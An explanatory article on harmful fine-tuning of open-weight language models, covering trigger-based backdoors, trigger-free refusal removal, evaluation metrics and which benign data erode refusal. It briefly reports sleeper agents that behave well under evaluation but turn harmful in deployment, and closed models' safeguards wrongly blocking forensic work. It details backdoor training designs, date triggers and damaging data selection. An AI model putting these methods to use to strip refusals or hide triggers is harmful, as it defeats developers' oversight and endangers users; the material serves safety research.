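# Trigger-based and trigger-free harmful fine-tuning attacks on open-weight language models

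## How fine-tuning removes refusal from open-weight models

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that lowers a language model's refusal, its trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A trigger-based attack trains the model to comply with harmful requests only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Security researchers call the result a backdoor. A trigger-free attack lowers refusal on ordinary inputs. Both types of attack matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train them further and the original developer cannot prevent it.

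### Weights, and the habit of refusing

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Users of a closed model can't access its weights and can only exchange text with it through the developer's interface. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see what people do with it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, alter it and pass it on.

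*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the model, and nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year.

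Open-weight models also have legitimate uses, including defensive ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. A person who wants a model that refuses less therefore does not necessarily intend harm.

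Language models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. The developer then applies instruction tuning, which trains the model on sample requests with good answers, and usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model according to people's judgements of its answers. Part of this later training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the open model that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, went through all three stages.

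Safety training does not reliably erase what a model learned in pretraining. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A model that refuses a request can therefore often still produce the answer, so an attacker only needs to remove the refusal.

### What the training optimises

Fine-tuning starts from the released weights $\theta$ and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes a set of target answers more probable. With $m$ examples, each made of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, Qi and colleagues write the objective as

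$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Minimising the negative logarithm maximises the log-likelihood of the answers given the prompts. The model generates one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and training raises the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

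The fine-tuning loss has no term for harm. A company training a polite customer-service assistant and an attacker training a model to comply with harmful requests minimise the same loss, using different examples.

Qi and colleagues used at most 100 harmful examples, and these largely removed refusal in both models they attacked, including on requests that appeared nowhere in the training data. Developers use thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning, but comparing the counts is misleading because the developer's refusal examples do not appear in the sum in the fine-tuning objective. They affect fine-tuning only through the starting point $\theta$, and no term in the objective pulls the weights back towards it.

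Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, unlikely tokens add much more to it than likely ones. If the refusal-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001, that token adds about 6.9 to the loss, whereas a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1. The gradient on a token's output score (its logit) has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability, which is 0.999 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Training the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse therefore produces the largest gradients near the start of the answer, where refusals and compliant answers diverge. After a compliant opening, the model often already gives the rest of the answer a fairly high probability.

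Qi and colleagues conclude that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. They infer this from how easily fine-tuning removed the changes, which is suggestive but indirect evidence. *RefusalGuard* (2026) directly tracks how ordinary fine-tuning affects the internal patterns that support refusal, and finds the worst damage in the middle-to-late layers.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how fine-tuning can damage alignment even when the data are harmless. The first updates may well avoid the parts of the weights that safe behaviour depends on, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers later updates into them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. Real models may not meet those conditions, so I would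 not treat the exponent as a forecast for any particular model.

Attackers do not even need the hardware to retrain a whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains, beside each chosen weight matrix, two thin matrices whose product is then added to it. The thin matrices often hold well under one percent as many numbers as the original, so the training fits on modest equipment and the result travels as a small file. (Abliteration, which cancels an internal direction that carries refusal, skips fine-tuning altogether.)

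### Who has anyone to hide from

Whether an attack needs to be stealthy depends on who else will look at the model.

When someone downloads a model and fine-tunes it for private use, no one screens the training data or tests the result. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what such an attacker could do. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in these areas, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The exercise did not involve concealment. Because a private owner has no one to hide the attack from, a trigger would be worth adding only if it made the attack stronger.

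10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed refusal, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Other people make most of the copies, which stay in circulation when an original is taken down. Only 24 percent of the original makers also redistribute models, and three accounts made 52 percent of the copies.

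Most of these publishers advertise what they have done, though, which is why 10a Labs could find the models largely by searching for telltale keywords. The same search would miss a publisher who strips refusal and presents the model as intact, so the count is weak evidence of how common covert alteration is. Such a publisher has reason to hide the change from anyone who runs a safety test after downloading the model. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification and redistribution make it easier for a single actor to slip in harmful behaviour, including backdoors.

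In the remaining case, a customer uses a provider's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training data, and the provider runs the training, keeps the weights and sells access to the resulting model. The provider can inspect the data before training and test the model afterwards, whereas someone who downloads a model usually sees only the finished weights.

Strictly speaking, this is not an open-weight setting, but much of the research on covert attacks began there, and its methods carry over to open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for altered open-weight models, runs several of those methods without disguising the attack, since an attacker who holds the weights doesn't need to hide it.

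### Measuring what an attack has done

The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. For a backdoored model, evaluators need to measure this rate both with and without the trigger. The hard part is deciding what counts as an answer.

The simplest method searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this can greatly overstate compliance. For one family of prompt attacks based on translation, phrase-matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0 percent), while a language model that judged the answers for substance counted 4 (2.7 percent). Of the 50 responses the researchers read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. These were prompt attacks on unaltered models, but phrase-matching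 would make the same error with a fine-tuned model that responds without refusing or helping.

Compliance rates also depend on how many attempts a study allows. If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-0.01)^K$, or about 60 percent for 90 attempts. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both allowed the same number of attempts.

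Qi and colleagues use a graded judgement instead. They give the model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that providers' usage policies prohibit, and have GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5, so a model whose responses were all rated 4 would have a harmfulness rate of zero. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 0.3 percent, or one response in 330.

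Later work mostly prefers the StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* together with 313 test prompts. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

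Suppose a model answers a harmful request, and the judge rates the answer 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These ratings are rescaled to $(4-1)/4 = 0.75$ and $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$, and the score is their average, 0.625. If the model had refused, the first factor would have made the score 0 regardless of the ratings. An answer with the lowest rating on both counts also scores 0, by design, because useless compliance helps an attacker no more than a refusal does.

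Souly and colleagues compared their score, StrongREJECT, with human ratings of 1,361 responses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, StrongREJECT overstated harm by 0.012, the GPT-4 judge from Qi and colleagues by 0.208, and phrase-matching by 0.484. Souly and colleagues were testing their own method, but a rival classifier, HarmBench, did almost exactly as well (0.013), which makes the result easier to believe. The responses came mostly from prompt attacks, so the size of each error may differ for fine-tuned models.

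A published StrongREJECT score is normally an average over many prompts, so a score of 0.5 could come from a model that refuses half the requests and answers the rest perfectly, or from one that gives a mediocre answer to all of them. The score also depends on the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two official versions of the evaluator and got averages of 0.85 and 0.76.

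Even a good harmfulness score is incomplete without a capability test. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it answers every request but its answers are useless. A judge may miss this because a fluent wrong answer can look specific and convincing. StrongREJECT's instructions even tell the judge to give the higher score when in doubt.

The usual check is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with up to ten options per question, so blind guessing scores around 10 percent. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B purely for the highest StrongREJECT score, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent. Their main comparisons therefore include only attacks that lower a model's original score by at most a tenth, which for Qwen3-8B means staying above roughly 53 percent. MMLU-Pro does not test harmful skills directly, but it is a reasonable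 proxy for general damage. In their experiments, when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, its scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by as much.

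## What a trigger is and what a trigger-based attack trains

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains backdoors with a harmless example. A developer trains a small model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then alters part of the training data so that some questions begin with a short, odd phrase, and in those examples the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The trained model agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it is still right about 88 percent of the time, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

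A trigger can be a phrase that changes the fine-tuned model's behavior when it appears in the prompt. In an attack on refusal, the trigger switches off the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) contrasts this with backdoors that add a new output, such as a fixed hostile sentence.

### Two conditions, four numbers

Write $\tau(x)$ for a harmful request $x$ that carries the trigger but still asks for the same thing. The trigger might be an extra word, a date in the system prompt or a different turn of phrase. Let $C_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ complies with $x$. Averaging over $n$ harmful test requests gives the model's untriggered compliance $U$ and its triggered compliance $T$:

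$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_\theta(x_i), \qquad T(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_\theta(\tau(x_i))$$

An attack that changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is trigger-based if the altered model still refuses when the trigger is absent but complies when it is present. This means $U(\theta')$ stays close to $U(\theta)$, while $T(\theta')$ is high and much higher than $T(\theta)$.

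In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) require backdoors to have two properties, effectiveness and non-destructiveness. Researchers usually measure effectiveness by the attack success rate on triggered inputs, and non-destructiveness by the "clean accuracy" on untriggered ones. A model can keep all its skill at ordinary tasks while refusing nothing, so the clean inputs have to include harmful requests, with refusal scored as the correct answer, as in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026).

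Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) also tested the trigger on the models before fine-tuning, so *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports every number needed for the definition. They used the same 330 harmful instructions as the 2023 fine-tuning study and again had GPT-4 judge the responses.

| Harmful responses (percent) | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
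| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, backdoored | 7.6 | 90.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, original | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, backdoored | 2.0 | 82.3 |

Both rates are needed to identify a backdoor, because a model that has stopped refusing altogether could also produce the 90.9 percent. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples with no trigger, it gave harmful responses to 88.9 percent of plain requests, and a stray word in those requests would probably have made little difference. Someone who saw only the 7.6 percent would infer a modest weakening of refusal and miss the attack. The results for the original models show that the trigger had no effect before fine-tuning.

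### Leakage

Leakage is a rise in untriggered compliance that a trigger-based attack causes as a side effect:

$$L = U(\theta') - U(\theta)$$

In the table, leakage for Llama-2-7B-Chat is 6.1 percentage points, or roughly 20 more harmful responses among the 330. For Gemma, it is 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Two models are too few to determine why the same attack leaked more on one than on the other.

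*Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark of triggers with useful purposes, such as making a model refuse harmful requests, uses "leakage" to mean the untriggered rate, without subtracting the original model's rate. The two usages agree only when the original rate is near zero, and it often isn't. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64 before any tampering. If its untriggered score were still 0.64 after an attack, leakage would be zero with the subtraction and 0.64 without it.

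An experiment in Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, shows how easily one can misread the raw rate. Kumar trained a small model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave one year, and safe code when it gave another. One backdoored version still wrote flawed code in 2 of 5 attempts under the safe year, which looks like heavy leakage. But the original model wrote flawed code 53 percent of the time under either year, so there is no sign that the backdoor raised the untriggered rate. (Five attempts are far too few to estimate that rate with any precision.)

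Tan, Huang and Li (2025) argue in *The 'Sure' Trap* that harmful answers in the training data can cause leakage, where a model complies even without the trigger, and so make the attack conspicuous. Their own backdoor uses no harmful answers. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with a one-word agreement when the trigger is present and a refusal when it is absent. Llama-3.2-1B then complied with about 80 percent of triggered requests and under 15 percent of untriggered ones. The researchers tested only requests that the original model had refused, so all of the untriggered compliance counts as a rise. A rise of under 15 points doesn't show an improvement on the 6 points that Llama-2-7B-Chat leaked after training on explicit harmful answers. However, the two experiments differ in model, judge and test requests, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the argument about harmful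 answers.

Tan and colleagues also found that a model can agree to a harmful request without complying with it. Under the trigger, the Llama models almost always opened with the one-word agreement but went on to produce harmful content in only 60 to 80 percent of cases. GPT-3.5, a closed model, learned to agree just as reliably but then stopped, so it almost never complied under the trigger. Counting agreeable openings would therefore have made both attacks look almost completely successful.

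### Two training designs under one name

Papers use "backdoor" for two training designs with different aims. The designs have no standard names, so this section calls them contrastive training and added-text training.

Contrastive training rewards refusal when the trigger is absent as well as compliance when it is present. If $r_i$ is a refusal and $a_j$ a harmful answer, the loss is

$$\sum_i -\log p\left(r_i \mid x_i;\ \theta'\right)\ +\ \sum_j -\log p\left(a_j \mid \tau(x_j);\ \theta'\right)$$

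The two sums use the same kind of requests, and sometimes identical ones. Only the trigger separates the examples the model is trained to refuse from those it is trained to answer, so the model can't get a low loss on both sums without learning to detect the trigger.

In added-text training, the harmful examples contain extra text, but the loss has no sum over refusals. Any harmless examples in the training set don't replace that sum, since they contain no harmful requests to refuse. A model can therefore get a low loss either by learning to comply only when it sees the extra text or by learning to comply with everything.

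Suppose a model gives a compliant answer with probability 0.99 whether or not the extra text is there. Its loss on each harmful example is $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01, so added-text training has almost nothing left to correct. Contrastive training also includes examples where the model must refuse. The model assigns those refusals a probability of at most 0.01, so its loss on each is at least $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6. Contrastive training therefore strongly penalises indiscriminate compliance, whereas with added-text training the outcome depends on how the model generalises.

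Most studies that try to build a refusal backdoor use contrastive training. Qi, Panda and colleagues do, and so does *On the Privacy of LLMs*, which describes the result as a conditional policy of refusing by default. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses the closest contrast, since it trains on each harmful request both with and without the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), which studies backdoors that survive when one model learns from another's outputs, adds large sets of refusals to preserve safe behaviour when the trigger is absent. Tan and colleagues' main experiment is also contrastive, though its triggered answers are harmless in themselves.

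In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a study from the research non-profit FAR.AI, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful examples that contained meaningless text, a style instruction or a jailbreak, then added the same text to the test requests. They call the version with meaningless text a backdoor, but none of their harmful examples train the model to refuse when the text is absent. Hossain and colleagues reused three of these attacks in TamperBench with only harmful data, so the training data contained no refusals.

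A private owner of the weights has no use for those refusals, but leaving them unmeasured limits what the results can show. Murphy and colleagues list ten combinations of training and testing, and none of them tests a jailbreak-tuned model on a harmful request without its added text. Their scores therefore measure $T(\theta')$ but not $U(\theta')$. A jailbreak-tuned model might refuse most plain requests or hardly any, and it would meet the definition of a trigger-based attack only if it refused most of them. These scores are not evidence that a stealthy backdoor can be just as strong.

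### Triggers, jailbreak prompts and style instructions

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets an unaltered model to comply with a harmful request. If adding the text to harmful requests raises the original model's compliance, so that $T(\theta)$ is well above $U(\theta)$, the text is a jailbreak prompt. If it raises compliance only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has made it a trigger.

In practice, the difference between a jailbreak prompt and a learned trigger is one of degree. Murphy and colleagues' "competing objectives" prompts are jailbreak prompts designed to make the model put helpfulness ahead of refusal. They generally had limited effect on untuned models but a much larger effect after fine-tuning. Such a prompt is partly a jailbreak and partly a learned trigger, and separating the two contributions requires testing it on the model both before and after fine-tuning.

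Even the researchers who design these texts can't always say whether a text is a trigger or a jailbreak. Murphy and colleagues list a sentence about the current date among their backdoors, but in their appendix they describe it as a jailbreak technique that exploits the model's sense of time. They say that another text, an irrelevant paragraph, might act as a trigger or might simply confuse the model. Telling the two apart requires testing the text on the unaltered model, because its wording isn't enough to go on.

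A style instruction is a request for a real change in the answer, such as simpler language or a more formal tone. Murphy and colleagues report that their style instructions do not work as jailbreaks on their own. After fine-tuning, a style instruction can both change how the answer reads and help determine whether the model answers at all.

A trigger that requests a style of answer creates two problems that a meaningless word does not. Ordinary users often ask for simple or formal answers, so they would set off the backdoor by accident. The requested style may also affect the score. StrongREJECT, for instance, rewards specific answers, and an answer written for a child is likely to be less specific, so some of the difference in score between two attacks could come from style rather than refusal.

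### Hard cases

A rare word is the simplest trigger because it is unrelated to the user's request, doesn't affect the original model's behaviour, and almost never appears by chance. Tan and colleagues found that common words produced about as much triggered compliance as rare ones, but made the model's untriggered behaviour more erratic when there were few poisoned examples. Common words also make untriggered behaviour harder to measure, because some of the test requests meant to be untriggered may contain the trigger word.

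A date can also be a trigger, and the user doesn't have to type it. System prompts often state the current date, and a model can learn to behave differently once that date reaches a certain year. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. Kumar recounts that these models behaved well under evaluation but turned harmful when the context, such as the year in the system prompt, suggested that they were in real use, and that the behaviour persisted through safety training. Researchers call such a cue a contextual trigger, as opposed to a token-level trigger such as a rare word. Kumar's database experiment follows the same pattern. The harm in his study was insecure code rather than lost refusal, but the definition still applies, because one can give a model the same harmful request under two different dates.

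A date trigger also shows that a trigger can be common. A model with this kind of backdoor refuses harmful requests from everyone until the chosen year. From then on, every conversation whose system prompt gives the true date contains the trigger, and users can't distinguish the result from a trigger-free attack.

A model that has learned to comply with harmful requests about chemistry and refuse all others has lost refusal in one subject area. Chemistry is not a trigger here, because $\tau(x)$ must contain the same request as $x$, and changing the topic from burglary to chemistry changes the request. A topic does count as a trigger when it belongs to the surroundings of the request, for example when a model refuses a question by itself but answers it in the middle of a conversation about gardening. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a related method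 called virtual prompt injection, which makes a model act in chosen scenarios as though its prompt contained an extra instruction. Such a scenario is a trigger in the strict sense only if it can change while the request stays the same.

Writing style passes this test because an attacker can rewrite a request in archaic or legalistic prose without changing what it asks for. The trigger is the style of the request, whereas a style instruction concerns the style of the answer. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list characters, words, sentences, text styles and grammatical patterns as triggers, and consider style one of the stealthier choices. But rewriting a whole request changes a lot at once, and the original model may refuse less often when requests are written in some styles, so the baseline matters more than it does for a single-word trigger.

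### The trigger and the data are separate choices

Hu and colleagues call characters and sentences "explicit triggers", and styles and sentence structures "implicit triggers". "Implicit" here describes how visible the trigger is in the input. Implicitly harmful data, by contrast, are training examples that contain no harmful content but still train a model to put obedience before refusal. An attack can use an implicit trigger without implicitly harmful data, and vice versa.

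The term "triggerless" is similarly confusing. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that needs no change to the input. The attacker submits the same image up to 5,000 times while the model randomly disables a small share of its internal units, and the attack counts as a success if at least one output is the desired one. This backdoor is dormant most of the time, whereas a trigger-free attack on refusal has no dormant state because it lowers refusal on ordinary requests.

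An attacker therefore has to choose whether compliance should depend on a trigger and how openly harmful the training data should be. The grid below shows compliance rates after fine-tuning for combinations of these choices. The triggered results for implicitly harmful and benign data come from Tan and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, and the rest come from Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

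| | Explicitly harmful data | Implicitly harmful data | Benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger-based** | Harmful answers with the trigger, refusals without it: 90.9% triggered, 7.6% untriggered | One-word agreement to harmful requests with the trigger, refusals without it: about 80% triggered, under 15% untriggered | One-word agreement to harmless requests with the trigger: about 20% triggered, 5% untriggered |
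| **Trigger-free** | Harmful answers: 88.9% | Training the model to see itself as completely obedient: 79.5% | Summaries of everyday dialogues: 23.4% |

Published experiments cover all six combinations, so each kind of data can be used with or without a trigger. Their figures don't establish which combination is strongest, because the models and tests differ.

Two of the placements are debatable. One is the trigger-based experiment with benign data, where the requests and replies contain nothing harmful, but the attacker still chose the replies to reward agreement. A stricter reader would call those data implicitly harmful and leave the benign cell empty. There is some logic to this, because there is no reason for an ordinary dataset to contain a trigger.

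Researchers usually treat the obedient-identity attack as trigger-free, but Tan and colleagues point out that it raises compliance when the tester invokes the obedient persona in the prompt. If the test prompts behind the 79.5 percent figure invoked the persona, the attack resembles training with added text, where the persona is that text, and its effect could be considerably smaller on a request that doesn't mention the persona.

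## Trigger-free attacks with harmful, implicitly harmful and benign data

A trigger-free attack makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests that contain no trigger. The attacker has no trigger to design, so the main choice is the training data. Qi and colleagues (2023) divided this data into three grades by how much harm a person reading the examples would notice.

Openly harmful data pair harmful requests with answers that comply. Implicitly harmful data look harmless but train the model to obey rather than refuse. Benign data are ordinary training material, such as everyday instructions with helpful answers, that is not intended to affect refusal.

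Whether an example is classed as harmful, implicitly harmful or benign depends partly on the model or tool that assesses it. Neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of their implicitly harmful examples. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) instructed a newer model to look for hidden intent, and it rated the same examples as harmful. The label "benign" is also approximate. Most of these studies use Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, as their benign data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated content check on Alpaca that flagged 0.6 percent of the examples.

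### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested each model on their 330 harmful requests and scored the responses with their GPT-4 judge. The table gives the harmfulness rates in percent. Dolly is a dataset similar to Alpaca, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images.

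| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 0.3 → 50.0 | 1.8 → 88.8 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 0.3 → 80.0 | 1.8 → 91.8 |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples (highest result) | 0 → 72.1 | 0 → 87.3 |
| Alpaca | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Dolly | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0 → 18.8 | not tested |

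Both models date from 2023, so the rates do not show how a current model would respond to the same data.

Surprisingly, ten implicitly harmful examples made Llama-2-7b-Chat more harmful than ten openly harmful ones did. The test conditions may explain some of this, because the researchers invoked the obedient persona in the system prompt and in every test request. The original models had a harmfulness rate of zero under the same conditions, so the persona alone did not jailbreak them. But the rates of 72.1 and 87.3 percent measure compliance when the persona was present as a trigger, so they don't establish that the attack is trigger-free.

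Xie and colleagues also dispute the explanation that the attack works by giving the model an obedient identity. When they reordered the same ten examples, the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7b fell from 78 percent to as low as 8 percent. Reordering doesn't change what the examples say about the model's identity, so the attack should still have worked if it relied on an identity change. They suspect that it depended on how the dataset was composed.

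Xie and colleagues then compared several kinds of data on ten models, five open-weight and five closed. Openly harmful data produced harmful answers to 97 percent of requests on average, and to at least 95 percent on every model. The reordered implicitly harmful data averaged 32 percent, ranging from 11 percent on GPT-4o to 50 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. Alpaca averaged 39 percent. Xie and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, and reordering the examples made the older attack look weaker. Even so, an attack that depends this much on the order of ten examples is fragile, and the 2023 results probably overstate how dangerous implicitly harmful data generally are.

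In both of the 2023 models, fine-tuning on each benign dataset weakened refusal most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly, or that the cause may lie in the pretraining data.

### How training affects requests it never included

Fine-tuning on one request can change the answer to another because the model uses the same weights for both. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the fine-tuning loss on an example $z$, which consists of a request and its target answer. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. The loss on some other example $z'$ then falls by approximately

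$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\ \nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) applies this standard approximation to refusal. Suppose $z'$ is a harmful request with a compliant answer. If the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and training on $z$ makes the model more likely to comply with $z'$ even though it has never seen $z'$.

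With openly harmful data, the gradients would align because each example replaces the opening of a refusal with the opening of an answer, and that change is much the same whether the request concerns fraud or malware. Implicitly harmful examples contain only harmless requests, but they also train the model to open with agreement.

The effect of benign data on safety is harder to explain, because a model that already answers harmless requests has little to learn about whether to answer. Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes without testing either. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned earlier. The other is that safety training balances helpfulness against avoiding harm, and fine-tuning only on helpful answers shifts that balance toward helpfulness.

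Safety-trained models also refuse some harmless requests, for instance because the wording resembles that of a harmful one. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on such requests, paired with ordinary helpful answers, teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse, and that this change may carry over to harmful requests.

To test this, they prepared four datasets with identical harmless answers but differently worded requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the requests in the four sets. After fine-tuning on each set, its average harmfulness on a separate set of harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on the original wording gave 1.00. The theory predicts this order, though each figure comes from a single training run.

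However, training a model on harmless requests that it initially refuses does not always make it comply with harmful ones. In another experiment, the model initially refused 94 percent of the requests in one harmless dataset and 91 percent in another. After training on the first, it answered 5 percent of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 69 percent after training on the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a superficial pattern in the first dataset, which let the model learn a narrow exception instead of refusing less in general.

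A more direct test of the theory would train the model to refuse the same requests. If the theory is right, this should leave the model's safety intact. Wang and colleagues trained two such models, and both had perfect safety scores. But in a separate test, one refused every harmless request and the other refused two thirds, so the safety scores are not evidence for or against the theory. The researchers report the question as unresolved.

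Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that benign fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they decoded the activations of a safety-trained Llama model layer by layer as it began to answer harmful requests. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

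They also copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the next token depends almost directly on that output, so copying it nearly copies the original model's answer. A repair experiment is more convincing. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples had broken refusal, further training on just ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. The model could hardly have learned which requests are harmful from ten examples alone, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

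### Which benign data do the most damage

Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attacker might look for the benign data that damage refusal most. Luxi He and colleagues showed that such data exist. They ranked benign examples by their similarity to a few harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. After training on the top Alpaca examples, the model gave fully harmful answers to 71 percent of test requests, compared with 13 percent after training on 100 random ones. For Dolly, the figures were 53 and 8 percent. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 66 percent, so the selected Alpaca examples did at least as much damage.

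The selected examples included many lists, bullet points and mathematics problems. Random samples of mathematics data also did more damage than random samples of general instructions, though it isn't obvious why a school mathematics problem should resemble a harmful request. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly examples only by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, fine-tuning on the top 100 led to harmful answers to 5 percent of requests, compared with 48 percent for the bottom 100. They needed a more refined measure to get the order right. The approximation for a single small step therefore gives reason to expect some transfer between requests, but it doesn't reliably predict how much transfer a full training run will cause.

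Later work casts doubt on how much the selection matters. Guo and colleagues applied He and colleagues' ranking to Alpaca with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised harmful compliance to 76 percent, and fine-tuning on the 100 ranked least dangerous still raised it to 53 percent. With a second ranking method and a version of the model that had extra safety training, the examples ranked least dangerous led to slightly more harmful compliance than random ones (71 versus 63 percent).

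Random Alpaca examples led to 13 percent harmful compliance in one study and 76 percent in the other. Both groups report the same main training settings, so the gap probably comes from the models, the test requests or the judges. For example, He et al. counted only answers with the highest harm rating, which would lower their figure.

The finding about mathematics has also not been replicated consistently. *RefusalGuard* reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than openly harmful data did. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same kind of problems and measured an average harmfulness score of 1.06, barely above the minimum of 1.

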